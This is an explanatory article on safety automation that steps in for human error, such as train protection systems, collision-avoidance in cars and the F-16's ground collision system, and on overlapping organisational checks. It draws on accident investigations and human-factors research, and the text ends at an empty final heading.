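# Conditional compensation and institutional redundancy as safety strategies in high-risk automated systems

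## What are conditional compensation and institutional redundancy?

Railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and hospitals all depend on people doing the right thing at the right moment, and people sometimes fail. Engineers and regulators have two broad ways of keeping such a failure from killing anyone. In *conditional compensation*, a machine makes up for a human lapse or limit only when stated conditions hold. For example, a car may brake when its driver has not. In *institutional redundancy*, several people, teams or organisations have overlapping duties to catch the same error, as when two nurses check the same dose or a regulator inspects what a company has already inspected.

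Neither phrase is an established technical term. Conditional compensation covers protective overrides, which are devices that intervene when a person's action or inaction is about to cause harm, and part of what human-factors researchers call adaptive automation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines the latter as a real-time change in the degree of automation in response to changing circumstances. It lists several near-synonyms, including adaptive aiding, dynamic function allocation and adjustable autonomy. Adaptive automation is broader than conditional compensation because an adaptive system may also return work to an operator who has too little to do. Institutional redundancy draws on organisational redundancy, the deliberate overlap of duties between people or agencies, and on defence in depth, the design principle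 of placing several different layers between a hazard and harm. Each layer is a safeguard, such as a wall, a valve or an inspector, and harm occurs only if all of them fail.

### A train at a red signal

In 1999, the driver of a suburban train failed to stop at a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London. The train collided head-on with a high-speed train, and 31 people died.

The Rail Safety and Standards Board's *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), issued for drivers and signallers, explains the two devices that Britain's main lines use against the error. The first, the Automatic Warning System (AWS), dates from the 1950s. A magnet between the rails, normally 180 metres before the signal, sets off a horn in the cab unless the signal is green. If the driver does not press a button within two or three seconds, the emergency brake comes on. But the horn is the same for yellow and red, so a driver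 can acknowledge it and still pass a red signal.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railway began to install widely in 2000, covers that case. Loops on the track at the signal transmit only while the signal is red, and equipment on any train that crosses them applies the brakes. Many signals also have a speed trap further back. Its first loop starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out. If the loops are *d* metres apart and the timer runs for *T* seconds, the threshold speed is *d*/*T* metres per second. Freight locomotives brake differently, so their timer runs a quarter longer, which lowers the threshold by 20%. TPWS does nothing if the driver slows down and stops as the signal requires.

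A machine's *trigger condition* is what it must detect before it warns, blocks or takes over. This condition can be hard to specify because equipment cannot always detect the error itself. According to *Train Protection Systems* (2024), a guide to the law from the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the brakes must apply when a train passes certain stop signals "without authority". Signallers sometimes authorise a driver to pass a red signal, but loops on the track cannot detect that authority. The driver of an authorised train therefore presses an override button, which suppresses the brake at the signal for about 20 seconds on most passenger trains and about 60 on slower freight trains. The equipment responds when a train passes a red signal and the button has not been pressed, which is a proxy for the driver's error and does not always match it.

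Three organisations also check the system this brake belongs to. The train company must run a safety management system that covers the risks of its operation. ORR certifies the company, inspects it and can prosecute it. After an accident, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) works out what happened. Its investigations are independent of the railway industry, do not assign blame, and have prevention as their sole purpose (RAIB, 2026). These organisations can find out whether the brake works, whether crews leave it switched on, and whether it was the right brake to install, but they cannot stop a train that has just passed a red signal.

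### Warning, blocking and taking over

A machine can compensate for a person in ways that differ greatly in force. A *warning* leaves both the decision and the action to the person, so it helps only someone who notices it, understands it and still has time to act. *Blocking* means that the machine rejects a dangerous command. For example, the interlocking in a signal box will not let a signaller clear two trains onto conflicting routes. Some TPWS units also block, by keeping the brakes on if they fail a self-test that runs when the driver opens the cab. Blocking suits cases where doing nothing is safe, as it generally is for a train standing in a station but not for an aircraft in flight. *Taking over* means that the machine carries out the action the person omitted. AWS first warns the driver with a horn, then takes over by applying the brake if the driver does not respond.

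Taking over also creates a *handover*, the passing of control from person to machine or back. After a TPWS intervention, the driver must stop and speak to the signaller. On the standard control panel, TPWS gives no audible warning, only a flashing light. RSSB warns that if the driver first presses the acknowledgement button a minute or more after the braking began, the light will go out at once and the driver may be unsure what caused the braking.

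Any such machine can fail to act when help is needed (a *missed intervention*) or act when it isn't (a *false intervention*). O'Hara and Higgins make the same distinction for alarms, with "misses" and "false positives". A more sensitive trigger usually means fewer missed interventions but more false ones, and where to set it depends on how likely and how serious each error is.

The two errors are also linked through how people respond to the machine. If it often interrupts them for what seems to them no reason, they may switch it off, and it will then miss everything. If it nearly always works, they may monitor it less, which is called *complacency*.

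Something close to the switching-off case happened in Wiltshire on 7 March 2015, to a thirteen-coach train hauled by a 1947 steam locomotive with modern safety equipment. According to RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), AWS had braked the train at a speed restriction, and the crew opened a valve behind the driving position to cancel the braking. On that locomotive AWS and TPWS applied the brakes through a single shared valve, so the crew had disabled both systems. The driver, distracted by activity in the cab, missed a yellow signal and then could not stop at the red one, and TPWS could not stop the train either. Nobody was hurt, but the train came to rest across a junction that another passenger train had passed through less than a minute earlier.

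AWS brakes only when nobody acknowledges its warning in time, so the trigger condition for the original braking had presumably been met. But RAIB found that AWS warnings on this locomotive were not always apparent to drivers, who were anxious to avoid delays. Braking that followed the system's rule could therefore still seem like a nuisance to them. RAIB judged that isolating the system had "almost certainly" become accepted practice among some crews on that engine.

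### A second part, a second person, a second organisation

Engineers usually use "redundancy" to mean a duplicate component, which protects against breakage. The Class 158, a British diesel train, has an emergency brake that runs through different controls from the ordinary brake, so the driver can still stop if the ordinary controls fail. Duplication protects much less against a design mistake, because the copy has the same mistake.

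A second person can notice things that nobody thought to install a sensor for. But two people in one cab share a view, a timetable and often a chain of command. At Wootton Bassett, according to ORR's *Prosecution Summary* (2016), the driver directed a colleague to turn the safety system off, and the colleague operated the valve.

Institutional redundancy refers to overlap between people and between organisations, not to duplicate parts. A second organisation has its own managers and reasons to investigate, and it may collect evidence that the train operator never sees. But it is much slower and further from the work.

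All three assume *independence*, meaning that the failure of one check does not make the failure of another more likely. Safety depends on the *joint miss rate*, the probability that every check misses the same hazard, which equals the product of the separate miss rates only if the checks are independent. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that redundancy has become a "design paradigm" through which regulators judge every complex technology, and that ambiguities within it lead them to predict imperfectly what redundancy will do in practice. The most obvious source of error is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. The shared valve at Wootton Bassett is a small mechanical example. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note on the political scientist Scott Sagan's paper about guards at nuclear sites, puts common-cause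 problems first among Sagan's reasons why extra protection can backfire.

A worse one killed a passenger in mid-Wales on 21 October 2024. The line near Talerddig has a newer form of protection, which supervises a train's speed continuously instead of at fixed points. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) reports that the driver of a westbound train braked for a planned stop in a passing loop. Three or four seconds later the signalling system applied the full brake automatically, and about six seconds after that it demanded the emergency brake as well. All of these brakes work by slowing the wheels, which stops a train only if the wheels grip the rail, and the rail was slippery that evening. Within the loop the train slowed at less than half the rate that full braking gives on a good rail. It ran about 1,080 metres past its stopping point and hit an oncoming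 train.

### Layers with holes

Designers who practise defence in depth try to make their layers different in kind, so that no single cause defeats them all. Fire protection at a nuclear plant is a standard example. The operator tries to prevent fires, installs equipment to detect and put out those that start, and makes sure the reactor can shut down safely even if a fire keeps burning.

The best-known illustration of this principle is the Swiss cheese model, developed by the British psychologist James Reason. Each layer is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice is usually stopped by the next, but an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason traced some holes to active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. He traced others to latent conditions, which designers, managers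 and rule-makers create, sometimes years before anything goes wrong.

The Talerddig accident involved both active and latent failures. Trains of that class have separate manual and automatic sanding systems, which drop sand on the rail when grip is poor. The driver did not use the manual system, which was an active failure. The automatic system did not work, probably because of dormant electrical faults. Staff had tested it the day before by pressing a button and watching sand come out, but the button drew power from a different circuit and bypassed the faulty wiring, so the test could not have revealed the faults. RAIB concluded that a working automatic sander would have prevented the accident. An older weakness was in a 2010 braking document for the signalling project, which assumed normal grip and relied on drivers' skill when rails were very slippery.

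The Swiss cheese model helps direct attention away from the last person to touch the controls, but it can mislead as a guide to how much protection several layers give. Its drawing of separate slices, each with its own scattered holes, suggests that the holes line up by bad luck. The slippery rail, however, made every brake ineffective, so another brake of the same kind would have added no protection.

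### Why designers combine them

The strategies work on different timescales and against different errors. TPWS responds to a lapse within seconds, before any manager or inspector could hear of it. It cannot detect that crews habitually isolate it or that a speed sign is in the wrong place. Such errors arise in design, maintenance and working practice, and they last for months or years, long enough for an organisation to find them. After Wootton Bassett, RAIB took fourteen months to publish its findings, which included a weak safety culture at the operator, West Coast Railways. The following month a court fined the company £200,000, with £64,000 in costs. In the prosecution, ORR cited a lack of procedures, training and monitoring to prevent intentional misuse of TPWS.

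Each strategy also depends on the other. A protective machine keeps working only if people maintain it, test it properly and stop others from disabling it. Its interventions, in turn, leave records of near mistakes, and a run of these may point to a fault in the system rather than the driver. These records can easily go unused. On one of the two trains that collided at Talerddig, the signalling system had applied the brakes automatically 17 times in the preceding 21 days. The operator did not know how often this happened, because it lacked the software to read the recorder and had to request usable data through Network Rail, which owns the track. RAIB thought that better access might have prompted the company to investigate and discover that the cab display could temporarily hide warnings of lower speed limits ahead.

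The overlap between organisations did not close the gap either. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised how heavily the new signalling relied on working sanders. ORR had inspected the operator in 2023–24, including how it trained drivers to use sanders and cope with slippery rails, and found nothing significant. Years earlier, before the trains entered service under the new signalling, ORR had sought assurance about how they would cope with low grip. It lost many of its documents from the following decade because of a computer storage problem in 2017, and those that survive do not show how it resolved the question.

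## When should a machine act in a person's place?

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) warns a train driver before it brakes, whereas the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes at once. Which design is better depends on how often people respond to warnings, how often the machine is wrong, and how much harm its errors do. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses a probability model to compare warning a driver with acting in the driver's place, both when the driver fails to do something necessary and when the driver does something dangerous.

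### A driver who does not brake

Suppose a car slows sharply and the distracted driver behind it does not brake. The machine in the second car monitors the road, and if it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. It helps only if it detects no braking. The machine can therefore be wrong about whether the situation is unsafe or about whether the driver is braking.

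In the model's notation, U is an unsafe situation and S a safe one. A means that the driver is acting, and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks indicate what the machine has detected, which may differ from the truth, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the machine detects danger when danger exists. If the machine applies the brakes itself, the probability that it prevents the accident is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

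If it only warns, the driver must also respond, which adds a third factor:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts|warning)

A warning works only if the driver heeds it, so warning never prevents more accidents than braking. For example, if the machine detects danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time, braking prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of the accidents. If 60% of drivers heed a warning, warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.60, or about 56%. Better sensors would not close this gap, because even a machine that never erred would prevent only 60% of the accidents by warning.

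In the model, braking always prevents the crash once it starts. At Talerddig, the automatic brakes came on and the train still hit another train, so 94% is an upper limit.

The machine can also intervene falsely in two ways. If the driver is already braking and the machine fails to detect it, the help is *unnecessary*. The probability of this, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A), should be small, since a car's electronics can easily detect pressure on the brake pedal. The effect is also minor, as the car only brakes a little harder than the driver expected. If the road is safe and the machine detects danger, the help is *wrong*, with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). These probabilities are the same whether the machine warns or brakes, but a wrong warning may annoy drivers and reduce their trust in the system, while wrong emergency braking could cause the car behind to hit this one.

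A machine can reduce wrong braking by waiting, because a real emergency becomes easier to tell from a harmless situation as it develops. A machine that brakes can wait longer than one that warns, since drivers need time to react to a warning. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a simulator experiment with distracted drivers in which the car ahead sometimes braked very hard. In those trials, the drivers had 10 collisions in 200 without an alarm, none with an early alarm based on stopping distance, and 3 with an alarm timed to each driver's usual braking. But in related research, some drivers who received early alarms began to brake in response to the alarm instead of the danger, and they braked late when the alarm failed to sound.

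### A driver who starts an unsafe lane change

In the second case, a driver is about to move into the next lane while a faster car approaches in it from behind. The machine now checks the driver first. If it detects the start of a lane change, which A now stands for, it checks whether the lane is safe. It can then warn the driver, or it can resist the steering in one of two ways. *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. *Hard protection* cancels the driver's steering, and the driver cannot override it. The probabilities of preventing an accident are:

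- Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)
- Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver breaks off|soft protection)
- Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver breaks off|warning)

Hard protection does best because it does not depend on the driver's cooperation. The equations don't determine whether soft protection does better than a warning, because that depends on how people react to each.

If the lane change is safe but the machine detects danger, the support is wrong, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). Hard protection prevents a legitimate manoeuvre, while soft protection lets the driver override it. If the driver is not changing lanes, support is unnecessary. Its probability is P("A"|NA) × P("U"|S) when the lane is clear and P("A"|NA) × P("U"|U) when it is not. An unnecessary warning is a nuisance, but a driver who is not trying to change lanes may never notice a stiffened wheel.

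The machine is more likely to misjudge the driver here than in the braking case. To step in before the car leaves its lane, it has to infer the driver's intention from clues such as mirror checks. Itoh reports that these checks rapidly become more frequent about ten seconds before a lane change.

The machine may also assess the traffic correctly and still block the best available action. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), imagines a tanker full of petrol that brakes suddenly when the driver behind is too close to stop. The driver swerves towards the next lane, where another car is approaching. Hard protection would keep the car on course for the tanker. Soft protection would let the driver choose the lesser danger, but it would also let a driver who had not seen the approaching car continue into the next lane.

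Inagaki accepts hard protection against one kind of error. In a car park, a driver who means to brake may press the accelerator instead. A machine that detects both the car park and the hard acceleration has fairly strong evidence that the driver did not mean to accelerate, so it can cut the power and apply the brakes, as the driver intended. It has no such evidence in a lane change, since the driver may have missed the other car, judged it far enough away or decided to swerve regardless.

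### Rare emergencies and the harm of false interventions

The 94% figure applies to emergencies, but cars are nearly always in safe situations. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the driver fails to respond to an emergency in one situation in 100,000, and that the machine wrongly detects danger in one safe situation in 10,000. In a million situations, the machine would brake in about 9.4 of the ten emergencies to which the driver did not respond. It would also wrongly detect danger about 100 times and, if the driver was not already braking, would brake in about 99 of these cases. That is about ten false interventions for every correct one, even though the machine classifies 99.99% of safe situations correctly.

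Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm on each side. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The same expected-value reasoning gives a rule for intervention. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency is real, given that the machine has detected one. Let *H* be the harm that acting avoids if the emergency is real, and *F* the harm that acting causes if it is not. On average, acting avoids harm of *pH* and causes harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. The machine should therefore act, rather than do nothing, when

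*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

or equivalently when *H*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example *p* is about 0.087, so the harm avoided must be more than about 10.5 times the harm of a false intervention. Preventing a fatal crash easily outweighs ten jolts on an empty road. It may not outweigh ten episodes of hard braking in dense motorway traffic.

Braking has to pass a stricter test when a warning is available, because it helps only the 40% of drivers who would still crash after a warning. If a needless warning does almost no harm, *H* must be more than about 26 times *F* (10.5 divided by 0.4) for braking to be better than warning. When a few seconds are available, the machine can warn first and brake only if necessary, as AWS does.

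The rule also favours narrow trigger conditions. If designers restrict a machine to places where unanswered emergencies are ten times as common, and its error rates stay the same, the number of false interventions for each real one will fall from ten to about one.

### When detection errors coincide

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities of detecting danger and detecting inaction because they assume that the two monitoring functions fail independently. This assumption hardly affects how many accidents the machine prevents. A machine that misses danger 5% of the time and inaction 1% of the time fails in 6% of emergencies if the two errors never coincide and in 5% if they coincide as often as possible, so it prevents between 94% and 95% of accidents.

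Independence between errors matters much more when a false intervention requires two errors at once. In the lane-change case, when the road is clear and the driver is holding the lane, the machine intervenes only if it misreads both the road and the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan call this combination negligible if the errors are independent. Suppose each error occurs 1% of the time. Independent errors would coincide once in 10,000 occasions, but a common-cause failure, such as a fault in a shared computer, could make them coincide as often as once in 100.

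The model also assumes that the machine detects hazards at its average rate when the driver has failed to act, but the conditions that cause the driver to fail may also impair the machine. Suppose that a tenth of dangerous situations occur in low sun, and that a camera detects 60% of hazards in low sun and about 99% in other conditions, for an average of 95%. If half of the hazards that drivers miss occur in low sun, because it dazzles drivers too, the camera detects only about 79% of them. A test on dangerous situations in general would therefore overstate how well the machine makes up for people.

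### How drivers react to help and to blocking

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) describes an experiment in which drivers in a moving simulator received an audible warning, automatic action or no help. Both kinds of help prevented accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan, drawing on this experiment and a later one, write that warnings worked less well than action because drivers sometimes disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept hard protection during a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning.

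Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The 2007 paper suggests a somewhat different explanation, that drivers accepted the machine's initiative as long as it could not surprise them. Designers should provide an override if drivers dislike being blocked, but a clear explanation of what the machine is doing might be enough if they dislike surprise. The experiments do not separate these explanations. They also used a machine that never misread the road or the driver, so they cannot show how willing drivers would be to accept it after several false interventions.

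Soft protection did well in the later experiment, but not in every situation. Itoh gives results for four traffic situations with ten runs each. In one, drivers crashed in all ten runs without help, in four with a warning and in none with soft protection. In another, they crashed in seven runs without help, in none with a warning and in one with soft protection. Across all four situations, drivers crashed 18 times without help, 4 times with a warning and 2 times with soft protection. These numbers are too small to show that soft protection is better than a warning.

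In one crash with soft protection, the wheel stiffened because of a car in the blind spot, but Itoh suggests that the driver thought it was responding to a different car. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, likewise conclude that wrong reasoning under uncertainty can undo the benefit of soft protection. An override lets people correct the machine's errors, but it also lets them reject correct help when they misunderstand the situation.

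O'Hara and Higgins review a later simulator experiment from the same research group, in which hard protection prevented the most collisions and warnings and soft protection were about equal. They report that drivers found all three acceptable but rated hard protection lowest. The experimenters, however, concluded that drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection, so the evidence that people resist blocking is mixed.

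Designers can also vary how forcefully a system intervenes depending on the hazard. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) tested a system of this kind on 42 drivers over a month. It intervened when the driver turned the wheel more than about five degrees towards a lane with a car in a dangerous position. If the driver could see part of that car through the front window, the system sounded a warning and stiffened the wheel. If the car was entirely in the blind spot, the system took over the steering. Collisions fell significantly as soon as drivers had the system, and their trust in it and understanding of it improved with further use and training. This design partly addresses the tanker problem because it leaves the decision to drivers when they can see the hazard and takes it from them when they cannot.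 It would still block a driver who had to swerve towards a car in the blind spot.

### Who should have final authority?

Many designers of automation would object to hard protection even if it prevented more accidents. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued for *human-centred automation*, in which people bear the ultimate responsibility for safety and must therefore remain in command. Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that a warning is consistent with this principle because the driver decides whether to follow it. A machine that decides to brake or block the steering is not fully consistent with it.

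The principle has also shaped law and engineering guidelines. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Guidelines from Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint effort of government, industry and universities, stated that drivers should be able to override an assistance system. When Inagaki wrote, automatic braking systems in Japan were designed to reduce the damage from collisions rather than prevent them, because regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention. Inagaki doubted that this fear applied to emergency braking. Drivers who relied on cruise control could relax or look for a turning, but relying on a brake that worked only in the last few seconds would risk death and give them no useful time.

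Two strong arguments support Billings's principle. A person may know something the machine cannot detect, as with the tanker. It would also be unfair to hold drivers responsible for a crash that a machine had stopped them from avoiding.

Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. A driver may understand the situation perfectly and still be too late to brake. They think it may be unwise to blame that driver simply because the rules gave the driver full authority. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, agree that human authority is generally desirable but argue that how authority should be allocated depends on the type of system and the situation. For emergencies, they recommend that the machine act immediately while telling the person what it is doing, which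 should reduce surprise without causing delay.

Inagaki and Sheridan go too far when they call intervention without the driver's consent "indispensable". They show with equations that it prevents more accidents than a warning does, but they do not weigh that benefit against the harm of false interventions. The case for intervening is strong when the person has no time to act and the machine can identify the error reliably, as with a driver who has not braked or has pressed the wrong pedal. It is much weaker when the person has time and may have good reasons that the machine cannot detect.

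An override is often a sensible compromise, but it does not always preserve human authority. Inagaki notes that a driver could hardly notice a fault in emergency braking, evaluate it and intervene within a few seconds. But a driver who is already turning the wheel can override automated steering by pushing harder.

### Other trigger conditions

Both cases in the model depend on detecting a specific error. Adaptive automation can also respond to signs that a person is about to make one. O'Hara and Higgins group its possible triggers into the operator's command, the operator's condition (such as fatigue or high workload), the operator's performance, the state of the system, particular events, and combinations of these.

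Poor performance is a fairly direct sign that someone needs help. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), which O'Hara and Higgins review, students supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles. They were best at noticing changes on a map when automation came on after their performance dropped, worse when it was always on, and worst with no automation. Their workload was also lowest with the adaptive automation. However, this trigger provides help only after performance declines, which may be too late if the first mistake could be fatal.

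A machine could help earlier if it responded to signs of high workload. Sebok and colleagues (2003) used brain activity to decide when students needed help with a tracking task. A second group received the same help at the same times as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random times. The first group performed best and reported the lowest workload. Since the second group received the same amount of help, the result suggests that timing matters. O'Hara and Higgins point out that many other studies compare adaptive automation only with no automation, so those studies cannot show whether the adaptation itself helped.

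But signs of a person's condition are noisy. Nose temperature, for example, falls under mental load but also when people are nervous. Itoh tried to detect from eye movements when drivers were doing mental arithmetic. For the four drivers reported, the method detected 59% to 88% of the distracted periods and gave false alarms in 5% to 17% of the others. These error rates are hundreds of times higher than the one in 10,000 assumed for the braking example, so a machine should not brake on such signs alone.

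They can still be useful as a first stage. Inagaki and Itoh describe a car whose driver keeps looking in the mirror for a gap in the next lane. The machine silently prepares the emergency brake because the driver may not be watching the road ahead, but it brakes only if the car in front slows sharply. If the machine is wrong about the driver's attention, the preparation does almost no harm.

Operators generally prefer to turn on automated help themselves. In one experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, people who controlled the level of automation performed better and felt more confident than those whose level changed with their performance, but they also had a higher workload. Operator control is least useful when a person is too busy to ask for help or doesn't know that help is needed. In another experiment, a system that combined operator commands with automatic changes generally led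 to better performance and lower workload than either method alone.

Any automatic trigger also needs a threshold, and O'Hara and Higgins found little research on how to set one. If a measurement fluctuates around the threshold, the machine may repeatedly take over a task and return it, which can distract the operator at a busy moment. One proposed remedy is for the machine to wait briefly to see whether the change lasts. That delay may be acceptable for a workload aid, but emergency braking leaves little time for it.

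Most of this evidence comes from students using simplified simulations, so it may not apply to trained crews in real control rooms. The nuclear industry has been cautious, and the adaptive systems that O'Hara and Higgins found in plant designs all relied on the operator's command. One of these systems manages normal operations in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor and reverts to manual control when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown.

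## How is a machine built that steps in only when needed?

A machine that acts only in emergencies must recognise them in time and respond in a way that reliably helps. The general engineering design for this is called *runtime assurance*. A protective mechanism sits between the main controller and the vehicle, passes safe commands through unchanged, and replaces or modifies unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main controller may be a person, an advanced autopilot or a neural network. The mechanism checks only what a command would do, not how the controller arrived at it.

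### Prediction, switching and return

The *Simplex architecture* is a form of runtime assurance that switches between two controllers. A monitor predicts whether the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. A backup controller, usually much simpler than the main one, constantly computes a safe response. Switching logic selects which controller's commands reach the vehicle and returns control to the main one when the danger is over.

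The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a smaller set of *safe* states, from which the vehicle can stay within its limits indefinitely. The monitor has to intervene before the vehicle leaves that set.

For a car heading towards a wall, the set has a simple formula. A car that travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at *a* metres per second squared needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. It is therefore safe as long as its distance from the wall, *d*, satisfies

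*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose the machine checks the driver's command ten times a second. It calculates where the command would put the car a tenth of a second later, and allows the command only if the brakes could still stop the car before the wall. At this speed, a car 26.5 metres from the wall would be 24.5 metres away at the next check, which is too close to stop, so the machine brakes now.

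Most vehicles are too complicated for such a formula. The machine can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted position, many times a second. It checks that the manoeuvre crosses no limit and ends in a state the vehicle can safely maintain, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. Errors in the prediction matter more when the simulated manoeuvre is longer.

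Designers also have to decide when the machine gives control back. If it does so as soon as the trigger condition ends, the main controller may steer straight back into danger, and control can switch rapidly between the two. A *latched* system avoids this by keeping control until a separate release condition holds, such as a clear path ahead or a person's confirmation that the problem is over.

### Why can the backup be trusted?

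Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, which is far too rare to measure by test flying. Nobody can show that a human pilot meets this standard, and complex software is also hard to verify. A backup controller is easier to verify because it has only one job and does not have to save fuel, complete a mission or keep passengers comfortable. Engineers also do not have to verify it again each time they update the main controller.

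The argument for the whole system goes step by step, starting with the vehicle in a safe state. If the main controller's next command leads to another safe state, the machine allows it. Otherwise it uses the backup, which by definition can keep the vehicle safe from where it is. Either way, the vehicle is still in a safe state at the next step, however bad the main controller is.

Some designs require a verified monitor and switch but not a verified backup. The backup proposes a recovery path, and the monitor checks it before allowing the vehicle to continue. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed the check.

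In both designs, the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. It fails if the real vehicle behaves differently, as the trains at Talerddig did when the rails gave less grip than was assumed in the signalling project. Designers can add a safety margin for such errors, but a larger margin makes the machine intervene earlier and more often.

The guarantee also covers only the limits that designers have specified, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. If separate systems handle the two dangers, the switch may deal with the ground first and let the aircraft cross the boundary. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. In self-driving cars, most of these mechanisms check for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level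 Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the checks to whether a command would leave the car able to finish its journey, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to fighter jets. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

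The system locates the jet by satellite and inertial navigation and compares its position with a stored digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now. In every recovery, the jet rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile plus a buffer, the system takes over and flies the recovery. It gives control back as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

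In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio to recover, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

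The system relies on timing because it has no sensor for unconsciousness. Its designers measured the *time available*, which is the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have pulled up before less than that remained, so a system that acts only below the threshold is unlikely to interrupt anyone who is in control.

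The system can trigger this late only because the recovery is quick and predictable. A jet that climbed slowly would have to start recovering earlier, perhaps while an alert pilot was still diving on purpose. For less agile aircraft, experimental versions evaluate three or more manoeuvres, such as turning left or right, and step in only when just one of them would still work.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

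The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The order seems backwards because the Air Force bought the system to prevent collisions. Shapiro explains the requirements in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article. To do no harm, the system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation. To avoid interfering, it must stay in the background while pilots fly low, fire at ground targets or practise dogfights.

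Because of this ranking, Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. Each exception leaves some crashes that the system will not prevent.

The designers accepted this because of how pilots react to false interventions. During development, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up" would lead pilots to turn the system off. Suppose a sensitive version prevented 98% of ground collisions when it was on, but half of pilots switched it off. It would prevent only 49% of collisions overall, fewer than a more restrained version that prevented 80% and that every pilot left on. Fighter pilots are especially demanding because they dive towards the ground deliberately and often, so even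 a low error rate per dive would produce many interruptions.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which is strong evidence that the recovery works once it begins. Showing that the system also stays passive throughout ordinary flying would require counting false interventions over many flights.

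According to Shapiro, the system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data behind that decision and found that they lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. Once the hours were added, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Installation on the F-16 began in September 2014.

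### How many pilots has it saved?

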